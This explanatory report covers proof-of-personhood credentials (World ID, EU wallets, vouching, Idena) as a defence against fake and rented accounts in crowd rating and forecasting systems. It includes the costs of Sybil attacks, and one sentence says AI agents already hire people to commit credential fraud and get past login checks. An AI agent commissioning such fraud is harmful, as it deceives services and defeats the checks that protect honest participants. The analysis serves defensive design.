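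If the newcomer matches nobody, World adds a public value to its registry, and the user's app keeps the corresponding private key. When a service asks for proof of personhood, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user holds the key to some entry in the registry without revealing which one. The app also sends a code called a nullifier, calculated roughly as

nullifier = hash(private key, service, action)

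A hash is a formula that always gives the same output for the same inputs, but that nobody can practically reverse. Suppose Alice joins a fact-checking site and her app sends a hashed code, A91. If she tries to open a second account there, the app sends A91 again and the site refuses. When she joins a forecasting site, her code might be 4C7, and the two sites can't tell that both codes are hers. Such a code is called a nullifier, and Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* tells developers to reject any proof whose nullifier they have already seen.

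The service decides what counts as an action. If the action is opening an account, each person gets one account and builds the history that the bridging algorithm and reputation weighting need. If each vote is a separate action, nobody can vote twice on the same note, but the service can't connect one person's votes on different notes. Without that link, it can't estimate the person's viewpoint or give them credit for past accuracy.

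Worldcoin's *Core Concepts* lists a weaker level of World ID that checks only for a unique mobile device, not an iris scan, so an operator with ten phones could pass it ten times. Software errors could also let one person sign up more than once. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists a missing check in one World component that allowed multiple sign-ups. A service that relies on World ID has to trust that auditors found all such errors.

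Losing the key is a bigger problem than losing a password, because the owner can't enrol as a new person with the same eyes. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, therefore added account recovery and support for several devices.

### Government records and vouching

A government could issue credentials without scanning anyone's eyes, because it already keeps records of its residents. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and each wallet must contain identity data that are unique to its holder within that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a way to turn these data into anonymous proofs. The wallet presents the data to one issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing the tokens. The holder uses up one token to open a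 session on a site. Even if the site shows the token to the issuer, the issuer can't tell whose it is.

In principle, a person can then appear as at most k visitors on a site in each period, or k₁ + k₂ + … if the site accepts several issuers. Today's wallets don't enforce this limit, because the issuer counts tokens per pseudonym and a user can delete a pseudonym and create another. With k = 10, someone who did this four times would have 50 tokens. The tokens also don't give the site a lasting identifier for each visitor, which Porcelli acknowledges a site would need for comments or votes. Crowd systems would need a wallet that gives each person exactly one pseudonym per site, but so far such a wallet has only been proposed.

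People can vouch for one another without a government or a biometric scanner. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that rely on people's judgments of one another. Siddarth and colleagues argue that signed statements from trusted organisations don't create new sources of legitimacy. Vouching can admit someone who has no identity documents, but as Douceur showed, members can also vouch for people who don't exist.

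Meeting in person is harder to fake. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes "pseudonym parties", gatherings held at the same time where each person who attends receives one token. This works because nobody can be at two gatherings at once. However, people have to keep attending, which is a lot to ask of someone who rates a few notes a month.

### What cryptography can prove

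*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines official credentials with vouching. Trusted authorities certify that someone is a unique person, and people give one another "relationship credentials" that record real-world dealings. A user could use both to show that they are unique and have a good reputation, without revealing who they are.

Cryptographers make such a claim precise by describing an imaginary referee who does the job perfectly and keeps every secret, then proving that an attacker can achieve no more against the real system than against the referee. Choudhuri and colleagues define standards of this kind for several properties, including Sybil resistance and unlinkability, and give efficient constructions that meet them.

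The proof relies on the authorities having enrolled each person only once. It can show that whoever used a key followed the rules, but not whether they were the person who enrolled, whether they wrote the answer themselves, or whether somebody paid them for it.

### Who uses World ID

World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population. In an April 2026 press release on Business Wire, World said people had used World ID more than 450 million times. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* mistakenly reports this as 450 million users, 25 times the number of people World says it has verified.

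World's partners include Zoom, DocuSign, Okta, Tinder and Reddit. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some tickets to its 2027 tour for verified people. As of December 2026, no major forecasting, fact-checking or rating service appears to require a personhood credential. Reddit is the partner most like a rating service, because its users vote on posts, but there is no sign that it counts only verified people's votes.

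A service that introduced such a requirement would probably lose most of its participants at first. If the roughly 605,000 people who take part in Community Notes each month had enrolled in World ID at the worldwide rate, only about 1,300 of them would qualify. Others might enrol to stay, but World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tools for Humanity has announced layoffs, as well as fees for apps that use World ID. It plans to concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which would make Orbs harder to find elsewhere.

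#### Agents with a person behind them

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that AgentKit works with x402 payments. World argues that websites block useful agents along with harmful ones because they can't tell them apart, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*.

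With AgentKit, one person can have many agents, and a service can set a single limit for all of them, according to Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents*. This could help systems that admit declared AI participants. A forecasting platform could let each person enter three bots, and an agent registry could count a thousand reviewer agents with the same owner as one reviewer. But the limit only works if the service turns away agents without a credential. AgentKit also can't show that two people's agents reached their views independently, since the agents may run the same model.

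### How operators took over accounts on Idena

Idena is a blockchain that tried to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. It came unusually close to meeting Douceur's condition that a system must test everyone at the same moment. Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at a set time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which formed a story. Few people could solve them fast enough to keep two accounts, and very few could keep three.

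In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. They found that the puzzles kept bots out during that time, although today's AI models could probably solve them. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. The owner could withdraw this money only by destroying the account's verified status, so a buyer risked the seller withdrawing the money and leaving the account worthless.

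Operators responded by hiring people instead of buying accounts. They paid participants to solve the puzzles, took the keys and collected the rewards of $2 to $14 per account each round. One Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

In March 2021, Idena began letting accounts join openly declared pools. Over the following year, the operators of large pools came to dominate the network:

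| | June 2021 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on their own | 62% | 27% |
| Accounts in pools of more than 15 | 22% | 61% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had contained more than 100 accounts, and found signs in every one that an operator had access to the members' keys. For example, accounts in the same pool acted simultaneously or one after another, and sent their earnings to the operator. Payments between pools suggested that only 23 operators ran them. By May 2022, those 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The share controlled by operators may be higher, because the study didn't check the smaller pools for shared keys.

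The study calls most of these participants "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given away. The evidence for that is weaker, since some may have chosen to let an operator manage their accounts. It rests partly on the absence of complaints and of advertisements for such a service. The evidence of payment is better, because the Russian and Indonesian operators, who controlled about 14% of accounts, admitted paying people. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they have an interest in how the project looks, but these findings don't make it look good. Whether the participants understood the arrangement matters little for a crowd system, because one operator controls many votes either way.

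Idena's voting rules limited pools better than its reward rules did. Each declared pool had only one vote, so large pools, which held 61% of accounts, had about 2.4% of votes. Operators accepted this because they wanted the rewards, and declaring a pool let them run one computer instead of one for every account. An operator who wants to change a product's rating or a forecast would have no reason to declare a pool, because that would give up all but one vote.

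### What it costs to rent a person

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring a proof of personhood system by what an attacker pays for each additional identity. Ideally, the first identity would be free and no amount of money would buy another. Idena's rewards give a rough idea of the real price. An account that earned $2 every three weeks made about $3 a month, and one that earned $14 a week made about $60 a month. To profit, an operator had to pay people less than their accounts earned.

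The table compares the $3 monthly phone plan from the Community Notes example with an illustrative rent of $10 a month.

| Accounts needed | Phone numbers | Rented people |
|---|---|---|
| 10, to move one note | $30 | $100 |
| 1,000, to move it if X sampled 1% of contributors | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| 109,142, as in Polymarket's "Lander" network | about $327,000 | about $1.1 million |

For small attacks, the extra $70 would hardly matter. Renting might even be cheaper, because an operator could pay one month's rent to ten people whose accounts are already old enough to vote, but would have to pay for six months of new phone plans before the first vote.

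Large attacks become much harder because the operator has to find a real person for each account, whatever the price. For "Lander", $1.1 million in rent would have been about 17 times its trading losses. Recruits can also expose the scheme. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten recruits and almost 100% with a thousand. The Idena case suggests that the risk per person can be far lower when recruits know little about what they have joined.

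A credential also makes bans more effective. An operator can replace a banned phone number for a few dollars, but to replace a banned credential, the operator has to find another person. An honest participant banned by mistake also can't return with a new account, which makes a fair appeals process more important.

#### Can issuers prevent renting?

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to AI, to appear if a person can use a credential to verify any number of accounts on a service. They propose a strict limit on the number of accounts per person. They concede that someone could still give an AI their only account, but argue that one account does far less damage than many. This argument is convincing for spam or fraud on a dating site, where harm grows with the number of accounts, but less so for a note whose outcome ten votes can change,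 because a campaign office with ten staff already has enough people to cast those votes.

According to notes that Dock published from a talk on World ID, the credential is meant to be hard to share except by explicit delegation. World has also considered checking the user's face on their phone, but Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that World acknowledged in its white paper that it couldn't fully trust the phone to run the check as intended. They also mention allegations, based on social media posts, that people were selling World IDs.

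Someone who sells a World ID may be able to return to an Orb and have it reissued, which makes buying one risky. An operator can avoid that risk by paying the owner for each vote after seeing it. Regular face checks wouldn't stop these payments, because the real owner is there to pass them. Idena made people prove they were human every few weeks, and operators kept paying them.

Porcelli describes two cryptographic deterrents that have not been implemented. One would reveal the identity of a person who used their tokens too often in one place. The other would make selling access dangerous by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. Neither would deter someone who votes as instructed from their own phone without giving anyone else access.

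Porcelli also cites research on a marketplace where AI agents offer bounties to human workers. Some of the tasks involve credential fraud or getting past login checks, and the median payment for these is $25. AI agents can therefore already hire people for this kind of work, though the $25 is not the price of a personhood credential.

Unlinkability makes people hired to vote harder to detect. If an operator hired the same thousand people to vote on five sites, each person would have a different pseudonym on each site, so the sites couldn't find the group by comparing lists of accounts. Each site would have to find it from voting patterns, as Community Notes does when it looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together.

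### Exclusion, privacy and control by issuers

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that credentials could exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. The EU wallet would exclude anyone without a suitable device or without identity data from a member state. Adler and colleagues argue that several issuers could serve different groups, that services could make credentials optional, and that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.

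Optional credentials create a problem for crowd systems. If unverified accounts count as much as verified ones, someone running fake accounts can keep using them. If they count for less, people who can't get a credential have less say in which notes appear or which products rank highly.

The main privacy objection is that people may speak less freely if they think someone can trace their accounts. Unlinkable pseudonyms partly address this, but Adler and colleagues accept that people also need to feel anonymous, and that websites can still track them in other ways. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer would still know who held tokens and how often they collected more, but not which sites they visited.

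Regulators have focused on how World collects and keeps biometric data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in the country for up to three months, after complaints, some of them about the scanning of minors. In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator, which supervises World under EU data protection law, ordered it to provide a proper way to delete data, and World appealed. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for iris scans because payment could compromise their consent. World has also met resistance in Portugal, Kenya, Hong Kong and South Korea, according to Biometric Update.

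The right to delete data conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. If World erased every trace of a person's iris, that person could enrol again as someone new. Splitting the iris code into shares makes a leak less dangerous, but World's duplicate check still needs those shares. Adler and colleagues suggest that credential systems might offer a "right to be forgotten". An issuer could do so safely only if it kept enough information to recognise the person later, or if the old credential expired before the person could get a new one.

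Issuers could also abuse their control over who gets a credential. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Revoking someone's EU identity data would stop them from getting new tokens, though Porcelli notes that their existing tokens would work until the end of the period. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. If it made a thousand, a fact-checking site would receive a thousand valid proofs, and the privacy protections would prevent it from checking who was behind them.

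Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Audits could compare the number of credentials with enrolment records. More issuers make it harder for any one of them to silence a person, but each additional issuer could give everyone another account and could create false credentials. A crowd system could cap the combined weight of votes from any one issuer's credentials, but the votes of honest people who used the most popular issuer would then count for less than other people's.
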